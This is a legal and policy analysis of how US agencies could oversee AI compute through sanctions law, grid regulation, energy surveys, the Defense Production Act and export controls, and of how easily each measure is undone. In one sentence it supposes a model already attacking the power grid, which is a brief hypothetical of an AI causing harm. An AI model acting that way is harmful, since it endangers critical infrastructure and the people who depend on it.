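The best argument for the order is that foreign spies want to steal the weights of the most capable models and could use them to attack American power grids and banks. That threat comes from abroad, much like the one behind the 2015 cyber emergency. Judges have almost never rejected a president's finding that an emergency exists, and in the tariff case the government argued that courts could not review such a finding at all. An emergency declaration based on this threat might well survive a court challenge.

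But declaring an emergency would not give any foreigner an interest in the company's property, which IEEPA requires separately. Someone who might later steal the model's weights or buy the model has no property interest in it yet. A manufacturer normally keeps no interest in chips it has sold and been paid for, so the chips' origin in Taiwan would not supply the foreign interest either, though the Center for American Progress raised that theory in 2024.

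The law's history supports the same conclusion. IEEPA replaced the peacetime powers of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Franklin Roosevelt had invoked to close the country's banks in 1933. A House committee explained in 1977 that the new law left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. It also left out the power to seize records, which is a reason to doubt that IEEPA authorizes a forced search of a data center.

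Most real laboratories have more foreign ties than the one in this example. A foreign bank that lends against a laboratory's chips has an interest in those chips, and the president could regulate the loan. He could allow it only if the laboratory protected its model weights and reported large training runs. The laboratory could avoid these conditions by borrowing from an American bank. The conditions would also have to address the foreign threat, so a requirement to guard against theft would be easier to defend than a requirement to test whether the model might displace workers.

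Foreign sales give the government more leverage, because few developers would give them up. The president could forbid a developer to sell its service abroad until it passed a security review. If the review covered how the developer trained the model, it would influence training in the United States. The developer could argue that the model's outputs are exempt informational materials. And if it kept the model for its own research, there would be no sale to forbid.

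## What can energy regulators demand of data centers?

Unlike export controls and IEEPA, energy law can reach an American developer that trains a model in the United States on its own chips. Most large clusters draw electricity from the public grid, whose regulators can ask where a data center is, how much power it will take and how it behaves when a line fails. But Congress gave them that authority to keep power reliable and fairly priced, so they can learn very little about what a data center's owner is computing.

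### Wires, wholesale power and the retail customer

FERC's main authority under the Federal Power Act covers interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) acknowledges that states regulate the terms of a data center's retail power purchases, which companies may sell to it, and where it can build. Data centers usually buy power from a local utility, so FERC mostly reaches them indirectly, by regulating the transmission service the utility uses to carry that power.

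FERC has even less authority in most of Texas, because the main grid there operates almost entirely within the state. Under a 2025 Texas law, new customers of 75 megawatts or more must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency. The state's utility commission adopted connection rules in September after dropping a nonrefundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A new cluster of 100,000 H100s on that grid would draw about 140 megawatts, so it would come under those state rules.

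### The energy secretary's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to standardize how customers with loads above 20 megawatts connect to the transmission system, and to finish by the end of April 2026. He used Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a deadline for its response. According to White & Case, the department based the request on a claim that FERC has jurisdiction over these connections. FERC had not clearly claimed that power before, and many state regulators considered it theirs.

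FERC announced in April that it would act. On June 18 it issued six orders, one to each regional grid operator under its authority, instead of writing the national rule. Each operator runs the transmission lines of many utilities under a tariff, which sets rates and terms of service. The operators had 60 days to defend their tariffs or explain how to fix them. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. FERC left Wright's docket, RM26-4, open for the parts of the country that have no regional operator.

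The largest operator is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. FERC suggested that PJM define a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 megawatts and connects above 69 kilovolts. It was concerned that PJM's tariff lacked several requirements for serving such customers:

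- Applicants would describe the load's characteristics and disclose any similar request they had pending elsewhere.
- PJM would receive hourly forecasts of demand and continuous measurements from the site.
- Transmission owners would install monitors fast enough to catch sudden swings in demand, and the customer would pay for them.
- PJM would be able to disconnect the site remotely when the grid's reliability required it.

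An overseer of AI would find much of this useful. The application would reveal a new site before it opened, and the hourly forecasts would show when machines were being added. But the information would go to PJM's engineers, and none of it concerns chips or models. FERC also framed the operating requirements as duties of the "transmission customer", normally the utility, which would have to pass them on through its contract with the data center.

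The grid operators took longer than 60 days. PJM asked for another 90 days in a related case on data centers built beside power plants, and FERC issued its *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026) in August. Howland (2026) reported the resulting proposals on November 17 in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM wants to study new large loads and new power plants together in one year-long review, although FERC had thought 60 to 90 days reasonable for a large-load study. Other proposals covered flexible customers, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer cost accounting. FERC is unlikely to rule on the proposals before 2027.

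A court challenge to the June orders would probably be premature, because their findings are preliminary. An opponent would normally have to wait for a final order and ask FERC to reconsider it before going to a federal appeals court. States would have the most to dispute, because FERC claimed exclusive authority over the studies that determine whether a large load needs new transmission lines and declined to decide how much further its authority extends.

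### Cutting data centers off first

PJM tested one of those limits in August 2026, when it asked FERC to approve a plan for severe shortages. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would have had utilities reduce supply to certain new large loads before any other customers. Data centers that brought enough new generation to cover their own needs would have been exempt, and the others could have switched to backup generators.

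FERC rejected the plan on October 9. It wrote that because most large loads are retail customers, the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). That choice belongs to the states. FERC also thought the plan might discriminate unlawfully among customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In March, FERC had turned down a complaint seeking authority for PJM to refuse large loads outright because it was already considering the same issues in other cases (RTO Insider).

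It did accept one part of the August plan, a registry of all large loads, existing and new. PJM will record each site's size, location, opening date and backup generation, and share the information with states, utilities and regulators, subject to confidentiality rules. Two groups told FERC that as much as 70 percent of future US data center development may happen in PJM's region, so the registry could become the best official list of big computing sites in the country. However, it will also include factories and will not list the equipment at each site.

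### Reliability standards for computational loads

FERC can reach data centers more directly through Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005 after a blackout across the Northeast. The section covers "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", including those in Texas. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts mandatory standards and FERC approves them. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself.

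NERC has so far applied its standards mainly to utilities, grid operators and power plants. Data centers became a concern partly because of an incident in northern Virginia in July 2024. A fault on a transmission line made about 60 of them switch to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts within seconds. Grid operators must keep supply and demand equal at every moment, so a sudden drop in demand can be as dangerous as the loss of a power plant.

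In April 2026 NERC proposed to register "computational load entities". Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that the draft covered sites of at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than one megawatt of computing equipment. Twenty megawatts would run about 14,000 H100s, which would take nearly seven months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The draft would therefore have covered nearly every site that could plausibly train a frontier model on its own. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that NERC also sent an alert about these loads in May, but required responses only from companies already on its register.

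On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit one or more standards by December 31, along with criteria for deciding who must register. NERC (2026) then divided its proposed category into computational load owners and computational load operators, and on October 21 it asked FERC to approve both, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). A further filing, due on March 1, 2027, will describe the next phase of standards, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. No data center has to comply with any of these standards yet.

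If FERC approves the categories, it may be imposing reliability duties directly on a class of electricity consumers for the first time, according to the National Law Review. Registered companies face audits and fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, compared with a $10,000 fine for ignoring a DPA survey. They could also have to supply detailed models of how their equipment behaves. But a reliability standard can require only what the grid needs to run reliably. NERC could require a data center to stay connected through a brief voltage drop, or to protect its grid-connection controls from hackers, but it could not use the same authority to require protection for model weights.

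### Emergency orders under Section 202(c)

The energy secretary has a quicker power under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which he can use without notice, a hearing or FERC's consent. It applies during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". He may then order temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" he thinks will best meet the emergency.

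The act sets no fixed time limit for most of these orders. But an order that might conflict with an environmental law expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Congress added that limit in 2015, along with protection for companies that break environmental rules by complying with an order.

Until 2025, the department mostly issued such orders at the request of utilities or grid operators, for a few days around a storm or heat wave. Wright has used them to keep old power plants open. In May 2025 he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available days before it was due to close, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. Similar orders followed for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Michigan and several environmental groups have challenged the Campbell orders in court, arguing that a long-term worry about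 supply is not an emergency. The costs are also in dispute. In October 2026 FERC rejected, for the second time, a proposal by TransAlta to recover what it spent keeping its Centralia plant in Washington State available.

All of those orders increase supply. It is doubtful that the secretary can order a customer to use less electricity, because every verb in the statute describes producing or moving it. The government could argue that authority over "delivery" includes deciding which customers a utility must cut off when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. But that reading would let a federal official choose among retail customers, which FERC said PJM could not do, and a court would want to see a real shortage before considering the argument.

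The department came closest during a winter storm in January 2026, when it authorized grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. A data center running on its generators draws less or no power from the grid, but its chips keep running. The order might interrupt a training run if the generators could not carry the full load or ran out of diesel, which many sites store for only a day or two. The interruption would be a side effect of the order, and the run could resume from its last saved copy once power returned.

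A president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run might ask the energy secretary to treat the model itself as an emergency under the statute's phrase "other causes". But the causes listed before that phrase all concern the supply of electricity, and judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The argument would therefore be credible only if the model were already attacking the grid.

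### The Energy Information Administration's surveys

A 1974 statute lets the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, require anyone engaged in "major energy consumption", including data centers, to supply energy information. To check the answers, EIA staff may enter business premises after giving written notice, inspect them and copy records. The statute gives a clearer right of entry than the Defense Production Act does, though the owner could still insist on a warrant under *Marshall v. Barlow's*.

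In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to use its authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses full of specialized computers. The survey asked for each site's location, electricity use, number of machines and computing speed. Miners who refused to answer could be fined more than $10,000 a day. If the survey had gone ahead, it would have been a useful precedent for AI, because the EIA was treating the number and speed of machines as energy information.

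The EIA's survey of cryptocurrency miners failed because the agency tried to bypass the normal comment process. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to question ten or more people must normally take comments for 60 days, take them again for another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. The EIA asked for emergency approval, citing a sharp rise in the price of Bitcoin and the risk that extra mining could strain the grid in cold weather. The budget office agreed within days. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22, and a federal judge in Waco, Texas, temporarily blocked the survey the next day. By March 1 the EIA had agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and follow the normal procedure for any replacement.

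The cryptocurrency miners won on procedural grounds, and no court decided that the Energy Information Administration (EIA) lacks the power to ask large electricity users about their computers. A survey of data centers that followed the ordinary procedure would therefore be much easier to defend in court. In 2026 the agency began pilot studies of data centers' energy use in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia.

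To save time, an administration might try to avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act by questioning nine or fewer companies. So few companies own most of the world's AI compute that a short list would cover it. But the Office of Management and Budget's rules presume that a survey of a substantial majority of an industry involves at least ten respondents, and a judge could easily see the short list as an evasion.

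If the EIA promises to use survey answers only for statistics, federal law forbids it to pass a company's answers to another agency for enforcement. Officials could then learn the country's total number of AI chips but could not use the survey to decide which companies to inspect. The EIA could collect the information without that promise, but companies would resist more.

### From megawatts to operations

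Suppose officials know only that a site draws one gigawatt. One example of current hardware is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that draws about 140 kilowatts. Its published top speed is 180 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, excluding the speedup Nvidia advertises from sparsity.

1. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20 percent, which brings each rack to 168 kilowatts.
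2. One gigawatt divided by 168 kilowatts is about 5,950 racks, or 430,000 chips.
3. Together their top speed is about 1.07 × 10^21 operations per second.
4. Thirty days contain 2.59 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum for a month is about 2.8 × 10^27 operations.
5. At 40 percent of top speed, the site would perform about 1.1 × 10^27.

That is enough for eleven training runs at the threshold in BIS's proposed DPA rule, or one every 2.7 days. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions that cannot be checked from electricity readings. A site using older H100s would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations on the same power. Training at 8-bit precision could double the figure for the newer chips, and poorly written software could halve it. Electricity use therefore indicates computing capacity only roughly, probably to within a factor of three or four if officials know which chips the site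 uses.

Electricity data is more useful for ruling sites out. On the same assumptions, a 50-megawatt site, the smallest that PJM will register, would need about 54 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and a five-megawatt site would need about a year and a half. An agency looking for large training runs could safely ignore most of the country's data centers based on their electricity bills.

What the electricity was used for is much harder to establish. If the one-gigawatt site runs at full power for 30 days, its meter records 720 gigawatt-hours. Any of these uses could lie behind the reading:

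| What the owner did with the site | Result after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Trained one very large model at 40 percent of top speed | One run of 1.1 × 10^27 operations |
| Trained many smaller models at the same efficiency | Eleven runs of 10^26, or 110 runs of 10^25 |
| Answered users' questions with a finished model at 10 percent of top speed | About 1.4 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words) |

The last row assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Chips often run at a smaller fraction of their top speed when serving users than when training, because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. They still draw a lot of power while fetching it, so regulators can't reliably detect a low rate of calculation from the electricity bill.

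The pattern of a data center's power use over time can hint at whether it is training a model or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power demand can rise and fall sharply within seconds. Power demand from serving users changes gradually and tends to follow their waking hours. A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes or hour would miss the rapid swings. The fast monitors that FERC mentioned in its June order take dozens of readings a second, and an engineer might recognize a large training run from those readings.

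An owner can easily hide the power swings that suggest a site is training a model. The GB300's power supplies store energy to smooth them out, and operators can add batteries or have idle chips do pointless calculations. They already have reason to do so, since rapid swings damage equipment. NERC's future standards may limit those swings, which would remove the best electrical evidence of training. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for users. To find out what a site is training, officials would have to ask, most likely through the compulsory reports that Section 705 of the DPA allows.

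### Could a rule depend on what the computing is for?

FERC might try to avoid the measurement problem by basing its rules on what the computing is used for. For example, it could let hospitals' computers connect before AI training clusters, or have grid operators disconnect training runs first because no users are waiting for a response. It could even make a safety test a condition of connecting.

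The Federal Power Act forbids "undue" preference among customers, but it allows different treatment when customers differ in ways that matter to the service, such as size, location, sudden swings in demand and willingness to switch off. NERC's proposed categories single out computing, but they can be defended on electrical grounds because the Virginia incident showed that data centers react to faults in ways that ordinary customers do not. A model's potential to help someone make a biological weapon is not a relevant difference, because it does not affect electrical service.

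The Supreme Court rejected a comparable use of energy law in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked FERC's predecessor to prohibit employment discrimination by the utilities it regulated, because the law required it to serve the public interest. The Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute must be read in light of the statute's purposes, which here were plentiful supplies and reasonable prices. The commission could stop a utility from passing the costs of illegal discrimination on to its customers, but it had no general authority over discrimination. A FERC rule on AI safety would face the same objection and a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

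A data center's purpose can still matter indirectly, because some rules about electricity use would affect training more than serving customers. FERC wants grid operators to offer transmission service for large loads willing to use less power when the grid is strained. An owner can pause a training run more easily than it can stop answering paying customers, so this offer would probably attract more training than serving. A limit on rapid swings in power use would also affect training more. Both rules should be lawful because they depend on how the site uses electricity. Neither would give officials any control over which models a company trains, and a company could comply by buying batteries.

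A data center can avoid much of this regulation by generating its own power and staying off the grid. A cluster that runs entirely on its own gas turbines is outside FERC's transmission authority and NERC's standards, though the EIA could still survey it as a major consumer of energy. FERC has been rewriting PJM's rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, but those rules apply because the site still uses the transmission system. Going off the grid is expensive and makes outages harder to handle, so few companies would do it to avoid supplying telemetry, but many might if regulators could halt training runs.

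### How much the White House controls

Congress set up FERC as an independent commission. Its members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The energy secretary can require FERC to consider a proposal but not to adopt it. In January 2018, FERC unanimously rejected a plan by Trump's energy secretary to support coal and nuclear plants, even though Trump had appointed most of the commission's members.

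That independence is weaker now, and a FERC commissioner who defies the president can no longer count on keeping the job. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. That April Willie Phillips, a Democratic FERC commissioner, resigned after the White House asked him to. The Supreme Court has since let Trump remove members of other commissions with similar legal protection while their lawsuits continued, in cases beginning with *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025).

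FERC has still acted independently of the administration on large loads. Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that its June orders "stopped short" of what the administration wanted, although Wright's department publicly welcomed them. In January, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states had urged PJM to put the cost of new capacity on data centers that neither supplied their own capacity nor agreed to accept power cuts, but FERC rejected the curtailment plan nine months later. It has not ruled out stronger action. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, quotes Commissioner David LaCerte warning, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", that FERC would impose its own solutions if grid operators failed to act.

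A president who gained full control of FERC could have it demand more data from large sites, approve remote disconnection everywhere and press its claims against the states. But the president could not use it to regulate AI models, because the limits in *NAACP* come from the statute and apply whether or not the commission is independent.

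## How quickly can each measure start, and how easily can it be undone?

AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that takes two years to write may be out of date when it takes effect. An election may also come before the rule is finished. Biden left office with two rules on AI computing unfinished, and neither has ever bound a company. Measures that an official can impose quickly are also, to some extent, legally easy for a successor to lift, but some export controls that began overnight have lasted more than four years.

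### Days to take effect and days in force

The table shows the time from the day the president or a department acted to the day companies first had to comply. For measures still in force, the time shown runs to December 5, 2026.

| Measure | Time from decision to legal effect | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | Same day | About 42 days | BIS replaced it with a broader public rule |
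| Chip export rule, October 2022 | Same day for some parts | 1,520 days so far | Still in force, after several revisions |
| DPA survey of AI developers, January 2024 | 88 days | 360 days | Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Proposed DPA rule on quarterly AI reports | Never took effect | None | BIS had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order, 448 days after Biden signed it |
| Proposed know-your-customer rule | Not in effect 2,146 days after Trump's 2021 order | None | Unfinished |
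| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 122 days to the main compliance date | None, for most of its requirements | BIS gave up enforcement two days before that date and repealed the text 18 months later |
| Tariffs on China under IEEPA, February 2025 | 3 days | 381 days | The Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | About 90 minutes | 18 days | The commerce secretary withdrew it |
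| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Same day, with 90 days' grace for existing customers | 16 days so far | Still in force |

Nine cases are too few to prove much, and officials choose fast tools when they think a problem is urgent. But the ordinary procedure has the worst record, because neither rule the Commerce Department proposed for comment in 2024 has taken effect. The chip controls have lasted because both parties support them. The June letter ended after 18 days because Anthropic accepted the government's terms, and the speed with which it was issued had little to do with that.

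### Revoking an order and repealing a rule

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and does not have to take public comments or give reasons. But revoking an order does not repeal a rule that an agency has already finalized. If BIS had finalized its rule on AI reports before Trump took office, companies would have been legally required to keep reporting until BIS repealed it. BIS did not finalize the rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration.

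Repealing a Defense Production Act rule would normally take at least a month, because a court would probably apply the act's 30-day comment period to a repeal too. The U.S. Code also requires the agency to answer the comments in the final rule. Before Congress added these duties in 1992, an agency mainly had to state that it had consulted industry or explain why it could not, and a court could not strike down a rule merely because that statement was false.

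BIS would also need good reasons to repeal a rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that drivers would detach the belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, as it must for adopting one.

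*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. An agency must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a program that shielded from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children. Officials had not considered how heavily people relied on the program, or whether to keep part of it.

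Under these cases, an administration that wanted to repeal a final rule on AI reports would have to address BIS's earlier finding that the defense industry would need the most capable models. It could probably do so in a few pages, for instance by citing what officials now learn from voluntary reviews. The repeal might also go unchallenged in court. Insurers sued in *State Farm*, and immigrants and universities in *Regents*, because the repeals hurt them. The companies that file AI reports would mostly welcome a repeal, and a member of the public who wants safer AI usually can't show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

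Export rules are even easier to repeal, because ECRA exempts them from the APA's provisions on both rulemaking and judicial review, while the DPA's exemption covers only rulemaking. BIS can therefore repeal an export rule without taking comments, and a company ordinarily can't ask a judge whether BIS's reasons were good enough. The exemption from review matters more here, because the government can need adequate reasons to end even a program that began without public comment, as it did in *Regents*, where the program began with a memo.

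Repealing a rule can be slow even when the procedure is easy. BIS did not have to seek public comment before removing the Diffusion Rule, but it still took 18 months, presumably because officials had to agree on a replacement.

### Leaving a rule unenforced

BIS covered those 18 months by promising not to enforce the rule. This is the fastest way to neutralize a rule. It is also among the hardest to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

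A promise not to enforce a rule protects companies less than repeal does, because the government normally has five years to punish an export violation and a later administration might not honor the promise. If a company shipped chips in June 2025 without a license that the Diffusion Rule required, it could be penalized until June 2030. The company could answer that BIS had publicly told exporters it would not enforce the rule, and a judge would probably consider a penalty unfair. Since 2024, the government has had ten years to punish violations of IEEPA.

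### Rejection by Congress

Congress can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which then has about 60 working days to pass a resolution of disapproval. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough, but the president can veto it. Congress has therefore used the act mostly in the first months of a new presidency, against rules that the previous administration finished in its last months. When an agency issues a rule late in a session, the next Congress gets a new period to reject it.

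Congressional disapproval of a rule lasts longer than repeal, because the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. If BIS had finished its AI reporting rule in the autumn of 2024, the Republican Congress of 2025 could have disapproved it and barred BIS from issuing a similar one. Because BIS did not finish the rule then, it kept its full power under Section 705.

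The Congressional Review Act does not cover executive orders, because the president is not an agency. It also excludes rules that apply only to particular companies, as most is-informed letters do. General export rules appear to be covered, since ECRA's list of exemptions does not mention the act. The November rule on remote access is recent enough for the next Congress to reject, but Trump would have to sign a resolution against his own administration's rule.

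### The Defense Production Act's expiry dates

Most DPA powers can end without being revoked or repealed, because the act sets an expiry date for them. The sunset clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, ends Titles I, III and VII on that date, except for a few named sections. Section 705, which is part of Title VII, expires under this clause, but Section 708 does not.

| Provision | Possible use in compute oversight | What happens when the act lapses |
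|---|---|---|
| Title I | Rated orders and allocations of computing power | No new ones, but suppliers must still fill existing rated orders |
| Title III | Federal money with conditions | No new deals, but existing ones continue |
| Section 705 | Compulsory reports on clusters and training runs | Expires |
| Section 707 | Protection from damages for companies that obey orders | Continues |
| Section 708 | Voluntary agreements among developers | Continues |
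| Section 721 | Review of foreign investments | Continues |

Congress made the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. But officials can end an agreement, and under the U.S. Code the companies lose protection for anything they do afterward.

A lapse would also weaken Section 708, because the definition of "national defense", which includes critical infrastructure, is in Title VII and expires with it. During a lapse, someone suing over an agreement to slow AI training could argue that the agreement no longer served a defense purpose. The government could reply that Section 708 itself refers to defense needs that arise when an event destroys critical infrastructure.

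Congress has renewed the DPA's expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, often at the last moment and sometimes late. In 1990 it passed three extensions within two months, one for only five days. It then let the act lapse on October 20, while American forces were gathering for the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush had to rely on other statutes to give military orders priority. Congress renewed the act in August 1991 and backdated the renewal, as it did with two more late renewals in December 1991 and October 1992. Backdating can validate orders that officials gave during a gap, but the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would stop the government from prosecuting someone for ignoring them.

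The Defense Production Act most recently lapsed from September 30, 2025, until mid-November. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, though they could arguably still place rated orders under broad contracts that already had a rating. Agencies had issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in the seven fiscal years to 2024, so the exception for existing contracts covered a lot of work.

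Congress has since extended the act three times. The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill in December moved it to September 30. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 moved it to December 11. According to GovCon Wire, the Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, so the short extensions probably have more to do with the schedule for funding bills than with opposition to the DPA.

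By November 30, Congress had not dealt with the next deadline. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers had a handful of working days left and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested March 31 as the stopgap's end date, while some Democrats wanted February. A new stopgap would extend the DPA only if it included a provision to do so. The equivalent provision in the September law is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's text.

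The annual defense bill could also carry an extension. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would add a rewrite of the DPA to it. The House has passed its version of the defense bill, but as of mid-October the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) still listed the bill as unfinished on November 30. The longest proposed extension is in H.R. 7688, which the Congressional Research Service says would run to September 30, 2031, more than two and a half years into the next presidential term.

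If the act lapses again, BIS won't be able to send AI companies a new questionnaire or compel answers to an old one. It could still pursue a company that missed a deadline before the lapse, because the U.S. Code preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over earlier violations. The clause that preserves existing contracts also covers any "other obligation entered into" under the act, but that wording fits a subsidy agreement much better than a duty the government imposed. A standing rule requiring AI reports would therefore probably not bind anyone during a lapse. BIS's new survey of 3D printing could be the first affected if any of its answers are due after December 11.

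The president would have trouble finding another law to use in place of Section 705. IEEPA kept export controls in force when the old export statute lapsed in 2001, but the president could not use it to require reports on an American company's own chips unless a foreign interest was involved.

### Emergencies that continue year after year

An IEEPA measure lasts until the emergency it rests on ends, unless officials withdraw it sooner. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can end the emergency by proclamation at any time, or renew it each year by publishing a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary and informing Congress.

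Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature, but that was unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

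Emergencies therefore tend to last. The cyber emergency behind the proposed know-your-customer rule dates from April 2015 and has continued under three presidents. A finished know-your-customer rule could easily outlast a DPA rule, because the president can continue an emergency alone, while renewing the DPA takes a majority in both chambers of Congress. This is true even though an emergency must be continued every year and Congress has often renewed the DPA for five or six years at a time. The energy secretary has similarly used repeated orders to extend emergency measures for the Campbell coal plant.

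### Getting a judge to review a measure

A company's chance of getting a court to weigh an agency's reasons depends heavily on the statute:

| Statute | Ordinary judicial review | Main difficulty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Available against an agency's rule or survey | Section 705 gives officials wide discretion |
| ECRA | Not available | The company must show a constitutional violation or an extreme legal error |
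| IEEPA | Available against an agency | Judges defer on security, and the government may show them classified evidence in private |
| Federal Power Act | Available in a federal appeals court | The company must first ask FERC to reconsider, within 30 days |

The company can also challenge a DPA survey in court by refusing to answer it and raising its objections when BIS tries to enforce a subpoena. Few executives would challenge an export letter by ignoring it, because the criminal penalties are far heavier.

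ECRA bars court review, with exceptions for civil fines, which BIS may impose only after a formal hearing. Other challengers without a constitutional claim can argue only that the agency made an extreme error. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared that argument to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. To succeed, a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Section 4817 covers only technology that officials have already identified, and that limit might count as such a prohibition. If so, it would help a challenge to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

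A successful lawsuit might help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. It left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets judges set aside a rule for everyone, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from APA review. If Legion LegalTech had won in June, the court could probably have restored Legion's access to Fable 5 but not that of Anthropic's other foreign customers.

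Court review can also come too late. The cryptocurrency miners got an order against the Energy Information Administration's survey one day after suing, but the companies that defeated the tariffs waited about ten months for a final ruling. A letter that lasts 18 days will usually have ended before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

### What remains after repeal

The government normally keeps the information it has gathered, though the cryptocurrency miners' settlement was an exception. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not require BIS to delete the answers to its AI survey, and federal records law generally forbids officials to destroy such material without approval. If Section 705 lapses, its confidentiality rule may lapse too, but the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, would still forbid officials to disclose a company's confidential data. Some of the answers lose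 their value quickly, such as a developer's training plans for 2024, but the location of a large data center may still be accurate in ten years.

BIS's rules generally release exporters and their customers from a license's conditions once the same items no longer need a license. If a later administration stopped requiring licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf, G42 and Humain could probably stop meeting the security and reporting terms attached to the chips they already have. A promise in a DPA funding contract would last longer, because the act's sunset clause preserves existing contracts. A data center that had agreed to admit inspectors in return for a grant would still have to admit them after the DPA lapsed.

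Companies may also continue a practice after the measure that prompted it ends. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI safety institute test their models, and they kept working with its successor after Trump revoked Biden's order. Anthropic built its new classifier into Fable 5 to get the June controls lifted, so withdrawing the letter did not undo that change. A cloud company that has paid for a system to check its customers has little reason to scrap it, particularly now that the November rule effectively requires similar checks at data centers abroad.

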